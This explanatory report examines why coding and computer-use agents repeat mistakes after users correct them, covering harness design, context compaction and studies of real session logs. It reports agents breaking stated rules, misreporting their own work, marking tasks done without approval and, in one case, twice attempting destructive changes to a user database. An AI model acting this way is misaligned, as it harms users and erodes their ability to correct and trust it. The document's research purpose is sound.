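# Why coding and computer-use agents repeat mistakes their users have already corrected

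## What does it mean for an agent to repeat a mistake its user has corrected?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work for a person. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and acts on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two that run in a terminal. Computer-use agents work the same way in browsers, email and desktop programs. People steer these agents mostly by typing messages, many of which are corrections. Sometimes an agent follows a correction for a while, then makes the same mistake again later in the session.

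In a hypothetical session, a developer has a coding agent working on a website that uses pnpm, a tool that downloads the outside code a project depends on and records the exact versions in a "lockfile". The agent installs a package with npm, the more common tool for the same job. npm writes its own lockfile, so the project now has two, which may list different versions. The developer types "use pnpm, not npm". The agent deletes the extra lockfile, runs pnpm install, and uses pnpm whenever it has to choose between the two tools for the next hour. Forty turns later, while adding a calendar to a page, it runs npm install again.

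Using npm in a pnpm project is a realistic mistake for a coding agent. In *Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects*, a developer describes Claude Code's tendency to use npm and the resulting lockfile conflict. Anthropic's documentation on instruction files uses "always use pnpm, not npm" as its example of something a user might ask Claude Code to remember.

### How an agent works

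Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the language model inside an agent keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, creates the appearance of a conversation by sending the whole exchange again each time. In Willison's example, a user asks for a Python function that downloads a file, the model writes one, and the user tells it to use a different library. The model can act on that correction only because the harness sends it together with the original request and the first attempt.

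An agent adds tools to this arrangement. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI does this. The harness first assembles an input from general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message instead. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is a series of turns.

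A model's context is the text it receives on a given call. Codex CLI mostly adds to the context and leaves the earlier part alone, because the provider can then reuse computation from the previous call and charge less for it. A correction therefore stays where the user typed it, while file contents and command output quickly accumulate after it. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive illustration of a Claude Code session, the user's request to fix a bug takes up 45 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the first source file the agent reads takes up 2,400.

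Adding a correction also leaves the mistake in the context. By the fortieth turn of the pnpm session, the context contains the developer's correction and several pnpm commands, but it still contains the agent's original `npm install`. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes a context after repeated corrections as "polluted with failed approaches" and advises users to clear the session and write a better opening request after two failed corrections on the same issue.

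Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its own output. When a session nears this limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the files involved and important snippets from them, errors and how the agent fixed them, and the work still to do. It discards the full command output and the intermediate reasoning, and it can also lose detailed instructions that the user gave early on.

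### Where a correction can take hold

The model's parameters do not change during a session, so a user's correction can affect later steps only as text in the context, as a change on disk, or as a check in the harness.

Most corrections are text. The user types a message, and the model determines how much it influences each later call. Codex CLI gives each message a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness's own instructions rank above the user's messages, which rank above the agent's earlier replies. A user can also put the correction in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which holds standing rules that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, so a correction there stays in context. However, Anthropic tells users that Claude Code receives the file as a user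 message and tries to follow it, with no guarantee of strict compliance.

A change on disk lasts whatever happens to the agent's context. In the pnpm session, the agent deleted npm's lockfile, and the developer might also have edited the build script to call pnpm. But a file affects the agent's choices only if the agent reads or encounters it. The pnpm lockfile is good evidence of which tool to use, but nothing forces the agent to look at it before typing npm install.

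A check in the harness does not depend on the model. Claude Code and some other agents support hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as just before a command. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, a hook can refuse a command and send the model the reason. AI Hero's *How to Use Claude Code Hooks to Enforce the Right CLI* gives a short script for the pnpm case, which blocks any command that begins with "npm" and tells the agent to use pnpm. The script checks only the start of a line, so a command that first changes folder and then calls npm would get past it, and the page overstates the result when it claims that the wrong command becomes impossible to run. Still, in the cases the script covers, the developer's correction holds even if the model never sees it again.

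### What counts as a correction

A correction is a user message or action that tells the agent that something it did was wrong and should not happen again. A developer who says "Use pnpm, not npm" after one command clearly means it for later commands too. The correction becomes a side constraint, an instruction about how to do the work that stays in force as the goals change from turn to turn. When the goal at turn forty-three is the calendar, the agent still has to use pnpm.

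Users rarely say how far such a condition extends. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into lasting rules. For each correction, the system has to work out the behaviour the user wants, along with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It does not store instructions that concern only the current task, and it drops an existing requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. The pnpm sentence can sensibly be read the same way, since nobody would expect it to expire after an hour or to apply to an unrelated project that uses npm.

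Corrections made by action are harder to identify. A developer who dislikes an edit may undo it by hand and say nothing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs from 20,574 real sessions, counts a breakdown only when the developer visibly objects, so its data exclude silent repairs. The agent may miss them too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness adds a note to the context when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk. Such a note can report the change, but not the reason for it unless the developer writes it down.

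### Four patterns

In the simplest pattern, the agent goes back to a command or style the user has banned. The npm install at turn forty-three is one example. Others appear in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, where some agents kept asking for confirmation, or marking tasks as done without approval, after developers had repeatedly told them to stop.

An agent can also undo a fix that the user has accepted. Suppose a developer approves a build script that calls pnpm, and the agent later rewrites the script while working on something else and puts npm back without being asked. The fix is lost even though no one has run npm. Tang and colleagues describe agents that went back to an earlier visual style or deleted something the developer had asked them to keep. These reversals are easy to miss because they are part of a larger edit that may otherwise be fine.

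Sometimes an agent repeats a whole approach that its user has rejected. Say two of the website's packages need different versions of the same library, and the agent proposes moving one of the packages back to an old release. The developer refuses because the old release has a security hole. The agent tries two other solutions, both fail, and it then moves the package back anyway. The exact command may differ from the one the developer refused, so searching the log for identical commands might not find the repeat.

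Users are probably most baffled when an agent admits a mistake and then repeats it, for example by writing that it should have used pnpm and then running npm. Zhou and colleagues found agents that acknowledged a correction, or restated the rule in their own plan, and then delivered work that broke it. Tang and colleagues describe a case in which the admission came after the repeated error. A developer wanted to add passwordless login to an application, and the agent changed the application's cloud configuration in a way that replaced the database of user accounts. After the developer objected that this had destroyed user data, the agent prepared a change that would have deleted the database again. Only then did it write that it had repeated the mistake and needed to leave that part of the configuration alone. An admission adds text to the agent's context, but that may not prevent a third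 attempt.

One event can fit two of these patterns. They differ in what the user had already settled: a rule, a finished piece of work, a choice between methods, or an acknowledged error.

### Where the correction could have failed

Several different histories could lie behind the npm install at turn forty-three.

The correction may no longer have been in the agent's context. Compaction may have produced a summary that listed the installed packages but left out the rule about pnpm. Or the agent may have given the calendar work to a subagent, a helper with its own context. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent loads CLAUDE.md but not the conversation history, so it would never have received a correction made only in the chat.

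An agent can also repeat a mistake when the user's correction is still in its context but it does not act on it. Retention means that a rule is still present in the context, and compliance means that the agent's actions follow it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between the two the access–compliance gap. Tang and colleagues have a similar category for failures to follow an instruction that the agent clearly received, but they use it only when no more specific cause explains the failure.

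A more specific cause is the model's trained defaults, which are what its training makes it tend to do without instructions. Using npm to install JavaScript packages is probably one. In another example from Tang and colleagues, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that works in most Unix shells, but the machine's shell rejected it. Such a default can outweigh a rule that is still in the context, especially a short rule given long ago.

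The last possibility is a retry loop. Suppose pnpm install fails with a network error. The agent runs it again, adds an option, clears a cache, and on the fifth attempt tries npm, because by then the recent context is about getting an installation to succeed. *Wink* (2026) counts three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop, as well as repeated edits to one file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that sends the model a reminder after an error and gives up after three failed attempts to recover from the same error. An early version had no such limit on some reminders, and the agent began to loop on them.

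These histories look alike to the developer. Claude Code announces that it has compacted the conversation but doesn't display the summary, and the developer sees the same command, npm install, in every case. Researchers with full logs also have trouble telling them apart. When two of Tang and colleagues' annotators independently assigned causes to the same 100 episodes, they agreed on 65% of them, and the cause remained undetermined for more than a quarter of all episodes. Any claim about why a particular repeat occurred needs more evidence than the chat transcript.

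### What is not a repetition

If CLAUDE.md had contained the pnpm rule from the start and the agent had ignored it at turn three, that would have been a first failure to follow an instruction, because the user had not yet corrected anything. Studies often put first failures and repeated mistakes in one category. *Wink*, for example, groups ignored constraints and ignored feedback together as "specification drift", so you can't tell from a count of such cases how many came after a correction. An npm install that is already running when the user types a correction is also still the original mistake, because Claude Code passes the correction to the model only after the running tool calls finish.

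Users also change their minds. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions, distinguishes users who keep the same goal and correct the agent's output in detail from users who change the goal partway through. If the developer later asks for npm to match a client's setup, the agent that switches is following a newer instruction.

A repeated mistake is harder to identify when circumstances have made the second attempt reasonable. The developer refused the old release because of its security hole, but if the package's maintainers have since repaired that release, the objection no longer applies, even though nobody has withdrawn it. Following an outdated instruction can also do harm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of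 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Adding a single sentence stopped the rewrites, and both agents then reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The experiment tested instruction files, not corrections typed during a session, but a user would want the agent to report conflicts in either case. An agent that asks whether it may use npm for one package that pnpm cannot install has not repeated its mistake, but the agent in the invented session ran npm install without saying anything.

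## How often do agents break rules or lose corrections in real sessions?

No published study appears to report how often agents repeat a mistake after the user has corrected it. Researchers have measured overlapping problems, mainly how often users object to what an agent did and how often agents fail to follow an instruction. Tang and colleagues counted users' objections in detail, and several of the examples above come from their logs.

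### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues combined two collections of logs that developers had made public. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files inside a project, and the rest came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. The combined set has 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). About 12,200 of the sessions were in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 were on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

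The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and list the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or evidently meant. An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected, and the model had to quote the turns that showed the problem. It read whole sessions because an objection in turn eight may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn three.

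This first pass with GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. Some described behaviour that no developer had complained about. Others recorded a task as skipped when the log had left out the agent's tool calls. A second pass with the same model checked each claim against its quotations and kept 16,118 episodes. Two people then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, giving an average of 1.77 out of 2.

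The researchers labeled the remaining episodes by what the agent had done. An episode could have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
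| Wrote incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Tang and colleagues' first category, "developer constraint violation", covers violations of prohibitions, required steps and rules that the developer had already restated. Breaking the pnpm rule would belong here, whether for the first time or the fifth.

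Broken rules make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in editors, but they were less frequent per turn. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per user turn, against 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 2.5 broken rules per hundred turns on the command line and 4.3 in editors. This comparison is loose because a command-line turn often contains far more work by the agent, a developer who has handed over a long task may notice less of what goes wrong, and the two settings involve different agents and kinds of task. The difference in shares does not come only from combining two sources, because it also appears within the SpecStory logs alone (44.75% against 32.26%).

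The shares also depend on which failures developers complain about. A developer will probably object when an agent breaks a stated rule, but may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this uneven reporting, which probably makes rule-breaking look like a larger share of all failures than it is.

### What the cause labels can support

GPT-5.4 also assigned each episode one cause, or occasionally two. Tang and colleagues attribute 36.49% of episodes to an instruction-following failure, 4.30% to context loss and 2.44% to a default-driven override, in which the agent followed its usual habits instead of the developer's stated preference. The cause of 26.85% could not be determined. The remaining labels, such as an ambiguous request or an agent that acted before reading enough of the project, have less to do with corrections.

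These numbers do not establish that agents rarely lose a correction and mostly ignore the ones they have. Instruction-following failure, which accounts for 74% of the rule-breaking episodes, is only a fallback label, as explained above. The researchers say that direct evidence in the log supports 94% of these labels. Quotations from the log can show that the developer gave an instruction and the agent broke it, but they cannot rule out other causes.

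The researchers applied the context loss label when an agent contradicted something established earlier in the conversation, whether the agent had lost the information or merely failed to consult it. So some of the 4.30% may be cases in which the rule was still in the agent's context.

The model probably also mislabeled some cases of context loss as instruction-following failures. It assigned causes from a short record of each episode, containing a description and the quoted turns. Suppose Claude Code had compacted the pnpm session at turn thirty and left the rule out of its summary. The record would contain the developer's correction, the npm command at turn forty-three and the developer's complaint, but no sign of the compaction. The model could easily have concluded that the agent ignored the rule. The researchers also merged each subagent's output into the turn of the agent that called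 it. If a subagent ran npm because it had never received the correction, the main agent would appear to have disobeyed. Context loss in the sense of missing text may therefore be more common than 4.30% suggests, but the data are not enough to estimate by how much.

Cause labels were also less accurate than most of the others. On the 100 episodes that two researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 matched their agreed causes 72% of the time, against 84% for the form of the failure. When GPT-5.4 was asked about causes in a separate prompt, its answers matched its original labels on only 61% of 500 episodes. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.4 on causes about as often as the two researchers had agreed with each other, so causes seem hard to identify from a chat log, whoever does the labelling. With that much disagreement, the small gap between context loss and default-driven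 override is weak evidence about which cause is more common.

### Why an episode is not a repetition

An episode can be a first failure to follow an instruction, with no earlier correction. The rules for separating episodes also hide repeats. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to treat episodes as distinct when they involved different broken rules, different defects or different corrective actions by the developer, so three uses of npm in one session could become one episode. In the passwordless login case described earlier, the data treat the destroyed database and the second attempt to delete it as one episode. When the researchers studied which kinds of failure occur together, they recorded only whether each kind had appeared in a session.

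Calculating a repetition rate would also require knowing how many times the agent could have repeated the mistake. Suppose the agent in the pnpm session installed nine packages after the correction and used npm for one of them, a rate of one in nine. Tang and colleagues' data would include that breach if the developer complained, but not the eight times the agent complied. The logs are also a poor guide to whether a correction worked, since about nine in ten episodes have no clear resolution in the visible conversation.

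### Failures in the next session and over time

Failures are more likely in a session that follows one with failures. When a session contained at least one failure, the probability that the next session in the same repository also contained one was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. Each of the seven kinds of failure was also more likely than usual to appear in a session if it had appeared in the previous one. The effect was strongest for malformed or misdirected commands, which recurred at about four times their usual frequency among pairs of consecutive sessions that both contained a failure.

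Tang and colleagues take this to mean that such problems tend to recur until someone deals with their source. That makes sense for commands. If an agent joins commands with a symbol that the machine's shell rejects, it may well try the symbol again in the next session, which will use the same shell. But the researchers compared categories and did not check whether the same mistake had returned. Using npm against instructions on Monday and ignoring a request for shorter comments on Tuesday would both count as rule-breaking. Some repositories may also have harder tasks, or developers who complain more readily, and either would produce this pattern even if every mistake were new.

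The fitted overall rate of episodes fell by about 12 per hundred user turns between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of the fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which had a lower rate across the data as a whole. Tang and colleagues report separate trends for the two settings, but these cover the share of each kind of failure, not the overall rate.

Over the same period, rule-breaking made up a growing share of the episodes. It was the only kind of failure whose share rose significantly both in editors and on the command line. Its share could grow even if agents broke fewer rules. For example, if the total fell from 12 episodes per hundred turns to 6 while the share of rule-breaking rose from 30% to 45%, broken rules would fall from 3.6 per hundred turns to 2.7. The trend indicates that agents improved less at following stated rules than at other things, such as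 writing correct code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards respect for a developer's rules, but they cannot test this with their logs.

### How users manage agents in editors

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, gives some idea of how much effort users put into controlling agents. It covers 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot in an editor. A language model sorted all 74,998 of the developers' messages by purpose, and the researchers checked its work against 400 messages that people had labelled. The sessions also came from SpecStory, so the two studies overlap and do not confirm each other independently.

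In 6.14% of messages, developers set limits on what the agent could do, for example by telling it to analyse the code without changing it, or to stop and ask if it hit an error. The share was 7.46% at the start of a session and 5.90% afterwards, so developers evidently kept adding rules.

Another 7.21% of messages redirected an agent whose output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted, and 3.76% reported that an earlier fix had failed. Some of these look like complaints that an earlier correction hadn't worked. One developer asked why the agent wasn't following a file of user preferences, and another wrote "Nope, still gray." For each of the 20 kinds of message, developers were also at least 1.8 times as likely as usual to send one directly after another of the same kind.

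This is suggestive, but the labels describe a message's purpose, not its subject, so two redirections in a row might concern the same colour, or a colour and then a font. A failed fix also doesn't necessarily mean the agent ignored a correction, since it can try something new each time and still not find the bug.

Developers also managed agents by asking for plans and progress files, which a later session could read, and by supplying facts about the project, which they did in 8.46% of messages. They appear to have started new sessions to clear the context, as Anthropic advises. Within a session, a message about a failed fix was 5.19 times as likely as usual to follow another one. From one session to the next, it was only 1.19 times as likely, although developers generally carried on with the same kind of work. *Programming by Chat* interprets the drop as developers clearing the context. A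 simpler explanation for part of it is that a new session has no record of the earlier attempt, so a developer has little reason to write that the bug is "still" there.

### Counts that come closer to repetition

*Wink* describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents as they work and sends them a corrective note when they go wrong. To measure how common such problems were, the team had a language model examine about 43,000 records of agents' work from five weeks of ordinary use. It flagged failures to follow instructions in 15.95% of the records and unrequested changes in 6.62%, whether or not a developer had complained. The rate of failing to follow instructions ranged from 13.19% for agents using Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.69% for those using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

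These are rates per piece of work, which Tang and colleagues do not give. But the category mixes ignored feedback with other failures, so repeated mistakes can account for only part of the 15.95%. The team also tuned its classifiers to avoid false positives, so the classifiers probably missed some cases.

*Wink* measures how often agents recover after a correction, although the corrections came from software rather than users. In each of 1,627 conversations, the system intervened once because the agent had drifted from its instructions. A second model then reviewed the agent's next 15 steps and judged that it had stopped the misbehaviour and made progress in 87.83% of the conversations. In the other 12% or so, the agent returned to the misbehaviour or did not clearly recover.

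A user's experience over a long session could be much worse. Fifteen steps may cover a single turn, and in the pnpm session the agent followed the correction for an hour before it used npm again. The figure also leaves out every conversation in which the system stepped in more than once, about half of the 10,554 that the team collected. Some of these may have involved an agent that returned to the same mistake. The recovery rate in these conversations was lower, at about 80% across all kinds of misbehaviour.

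Zhou and colleagues analysed 32 transcripts of coding sessions, each around a million tokens long, and extracted 142 records that paired a user's correction with agent behaviour that violated it, an average of more than four per transcript. The records leave out corrections that the agents obeyed, so the share of corrections that agents violated can't be calculated from them. The definition is also loose enough to include the behaviour that prompted the correction, which would not be a repeat.

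The researchers then built 19 test tasks from these records and gave agents Mem0, a memory tool that stores past conversations and retrieves relevant parts of them. The agents violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied. This is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary sessions because each task came from a correction that an agent had already broken, and the researchers used repetition as one criterion for choosing tasks. The agents also had to apply the preferences in a new task, not later in the same conversation.

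At the other extreme, *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports no repeats. Developers added a written rule after each of nine kinds of coding error and checked whether the error came back. The paper counts 74 "session-exposures" without a recurrence, but this total counts later sessions separately for each error, and no rule had more than ten sessions after it. An agent also can't repeat an error in a session that never calls for the code in question. The paper presents the result as an observation from a single deployment, with no comparison group.

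The clearest documented example of repeated requests comes from GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which takes a written task and proposes code changes in a pull request. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests. Developers asked for further work in 42% of them, typically twice and in one case 25 times. The 8,798 rounds of requests include new ideas and extra requirements as well as corrections, and the researchers did not sort them all by subject. They read only 20 pull requests closely, which they chose as illustrations.

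Even among the 20, many rounds of feedback did not always mean repetition. One developer spent nine rounds mainly explaining what a feature should do, closed the pull request and gave Copilot the same task again. The second attempt took another six rounds, mostly about colours and layout.

In another project, a developer asked Copilot to use the name `File` instead of `FileObject`. Copilot made the change, but the developer closed the pull request and assigned the task again. On the second attempt, Copilot made the same naming mistake. The developer rewrote the task's title to make the expected name clear and started a third attempt. Copilot used the wrong name again, and the developer had to repeat the correction before accepting the work.

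## What happens to a correction when the agent's context is shortened or cleared?

A correction typed into the chat stays in the agent's context until the harness removes it. In a long session, the harness does this through compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. After that, the agent has a correction such as "use pnpm, not npm" only if the summary includes it or the harness reloads it from somewhere else.

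### How compaction works

The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction at a set point before the window is full, because the model that writes the summary has to read the whole conversation first. Most coding agents wait until the context fills 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing agents, starts at 90% by default and first warns the model to save notes if it has a memory tool. Anthropic's compaction feature for developers instead starts at a fixed number of tokens, which is 150,000 by default and can be set as low as 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*.

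Some harnesses cut down tool output before they ask for a summary. Claude Code shortens large tool outputs, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can replace the output of old tool calls with a short placeholder (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Neither method changes the user's messages, so a typed correction stays in the context, though the agent may lose the error output that led to it.

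When that isn't enough, the harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's default prompt for developers, which calls for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt from Pi, also in the paper, which the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw uses, requires seven fixed sections, including one for constraints and preferences. Developers who use Anthropic's feature can write their own prompt, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends when the default summary drops something a later turn needs. They can also keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones.

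The summary then replaces the conversation. In Anthropic's feature, the API drops every message before the summary, according to *Compaction*. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a context of 100,000 tokens shrank on average to about 1/182 of its length, and summaries were hardly longer for longer contexts. One model wrote 672 tokens for a 10,000-token context and 857 for one ten times as long, which left far less room for each instruction in the longer session.

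The agent continues from the summary, and at the next compaction the model summarises that summary together with the messages and tool output that have accumulated since. The harness usually still has the full transcript in storage, but summarising it again each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. They point out that each later compaction, working from the previous summary, can only discard more. After a compaction, Codex CLI warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

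The model also has to write the summary before the user's next request. If Claude Code compacts the pnpm session at turn thirty, before the developer has mentioned a calendar, the last few turns may have been about page layout, and a rule about installing packages can look like a detail from a finished job.

### What comes back from disk

Right after compaction, Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md in full from disk. According to Anthropic, it also rereads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the ones modified most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path. Claude Code also reloads skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of task, but cuts long ones short.

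After compaction, rules tied to one part of a project return only when the agent next works on that part. A developer can put a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or write a rule that applies only to certain files, and Claude Code loads these when the agent works on a matching file. They enter the context as part of the message history, so compaction summarises them with the rest. If a user had moved the pnpm rule into such a file to keep the main one short, the agent might install something before the rule reloaded.

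Suppose the developer gave the pnpm rule only in chat. After compaction, the agent might get back the web page it was editing and the list of the project's packages, but neither necessarily names the tool that installed the packages. The pnpm lockfile is still on disk, but Claude Code would reload it only if the agent had read or edited it, and even then the file is usually far too long to restore in full. So the rule survives only if the model wrote it into the summary. Clearing the session always loses a correction given only in chat, but the user at least knows it is gone.

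### Testing what summaries keep

Wang and colleagues built the ConPact tests to measure how often a summary keeps a user's side constraints. The tests use 15 rules, three of each of five kinds. An action rule limits what the agent may do, such as drafting emails without sending them. An information rule limits what it may reveal or write down, such as the user's phone number. A process rule sets out steps, such as searching the web before answering. A preference rule settles a choice between equally good options, such as metric over imperial units. "Use pnpm, not npm" would also be a preference rule. An output rule sets the form of a reply, such as bullet points only.

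They then inserted each rule into 50 long conversations, which gives 750 test cases for each way of shortening the context and each type of conversation. The conversations, each about 100,000 tokens long, came from three public collections: people chatting with ChatGPT, an agent using tools, and an agent doing long research tasks. By default, they added the rule to the first user message and then shortened the whole context with one of several methods. GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened context still contained the rule. A person who labelled 50 of the results without seeing GPT-5.4's judgments agreed with all of them.

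| How the context was shortened | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Delete less informative words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
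| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper reports that 17% of the rules survived on average, which matches the plain mean of these 24 results. This average is a poor guide to any particular agent, partly because it includes a method that keeps only the last five turns and so was bound to lose a rule placed in the first message. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, kept about 9% of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, kept about 50%, although the contexts it had to summarise were more than twice as long. It was tested on a smaller set of 300 cases.

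The prompt mattered too, but not consistently. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept almost every rule in the research tasks but only one in fifteen in the chats. Wang and colleagues also added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every rule meant to last. On the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Retention rose above 90% only when a separate small model collected the user's rules as they came in.

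The rules inserted in ConPact were instructions rather than corrections. In a real session, a correction usually follows a visible mistake, and the agent then apologizes and fixes it. That extra text might help a model notice the rule when it writes the summary, or it might make the issue look resolved, but ConPact doesn't test this.

### Length, placement and wording

Conversation length made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues shortened the tool-use contexts to 10,000 tokens, retention rose to about 90%, and it fell steadily as they lengthened them. This suggests that compacting earlier would help, but it would also mean compacting more often, and the experiment tested only one compaction at a time.

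Rules near the end of the conversation survived better than rules near the start. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, summaries of tool-use contexts kept 36% of the rules in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. The researchers think late rules survive better because they sit close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. They tested this by halving the contexts to 50,000 tokens, and the results fit this explanation. Retention rose to 59% for rules in the first message and 70% for those in the middle, but only to 81% for those in the last message, which were already next to the request.

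A correction made just before compaction is therefore much more likely to survive than one made an hour earlier. The user typed the pnpm rule near the start of the session, so it may well be lost, even though the agent has obeyed it ever since.

On the chats, retention of a rule rose quickly between one and ten repetitions and levelled off at around thirty. Few users would type the same correction thirty times, but an agent may repeat it too, for example by restating the rule in its plans.

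The wording of a rule also affected retention. In the tool-use contexts, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt had a retention rate of 24.4% for a rule with no special framing. Adding "For the rest of this session" before the rule raised the rate to 36.3%, and adding "This is an important constraint:" raised it to 38.3%. Using both phrases gave 37.1%, about the same as either phrase alone.

Whether a rule survived depended less on the kind of rule than on the model or the length of the conversation. Process rules generally survived least often. Preference rules survived most often with the Pi prompt, but even then gpt-oss-120b lost almost two-thirds of them.

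### From a missing rule to a broken one

A summary can drop a rule without any harm if the agent would have behaved that way in any case. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured compliance. After each compaction they asked the agent's model to choose between two courses of action, one of which broke the rule. They then compared three rates of compliance: C(none), when the model had the full conversation but had never received the rule; C(compacted), when the rule had been in the conversation before compaction; and C(best), when they repeated the rule after the summary, just before the question. They combine these in a measure called effective retention:

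Effective retention = (C(compacted) − C(none)) ÷ (C(best) − C(none))

An effective retention of 1 means the rule had as much effect after compaction as if the user had just repeated it, and 0 means it had no effect. On the tool-use contexts with the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b picked the compliant option 46.1% of the time without the rule, 60.7% after compaction and 98.4% with the rule repeated. The rule raised compliance by 14.6 points after compaction and by 52.3 points when repeated, so effective retention was about 28%.

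This figure includes more than the effect of compaction, because it is measured against the best case, a rule the user has just typed. With the full conversation in context and the rule in the first message, the model complied only 65.1% of the time. Compaction lowered compliance by a further 4.4 points. Most of the shortfall came from the model following a distant rule less reliably, even without compaction.

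A second test showed a clearer loss, with compaction erasing nearly all of the rules' effect. The researchers took six of the rules, gave the model tools such as one for sending email, and let it respond freely. It complied 27.8% of the time without the rule, 73.4% with the rule in the full conversation, and 31.8% after compaction. When the rule was repeated after the summary, it complied 99.7% of the time. These scores leave out responses the judge couldn't classify, but the gap between the full and compacted conversations is at least 21 points however those responses are counted.

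Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and change requests. One rule told whoever fixed the problem to ignore certain error messages. The rules were already in the context while a coding agent worked on each issue, so nobody had to insert them. No method of shortening the context kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved a surprisingly high 17.5%, because some agents had restated the rule as they worked.

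Even so, the model chose the compliant option in more than 80% of these cases after compaction, compared with 93 to 98% when the researchers repeated the rule. Without a version of the sessions that never contained the rules, it is unclear how much of that compliance came from the rules rather than ordinary good practice.

### Rules lost over many compactions

Most of the models in ConPact are smaller than the ones developers normally use for long coding sessions. Salle and colleagues tested larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on tasks long enough to need several compactions. All the agents ran in OpenCode.

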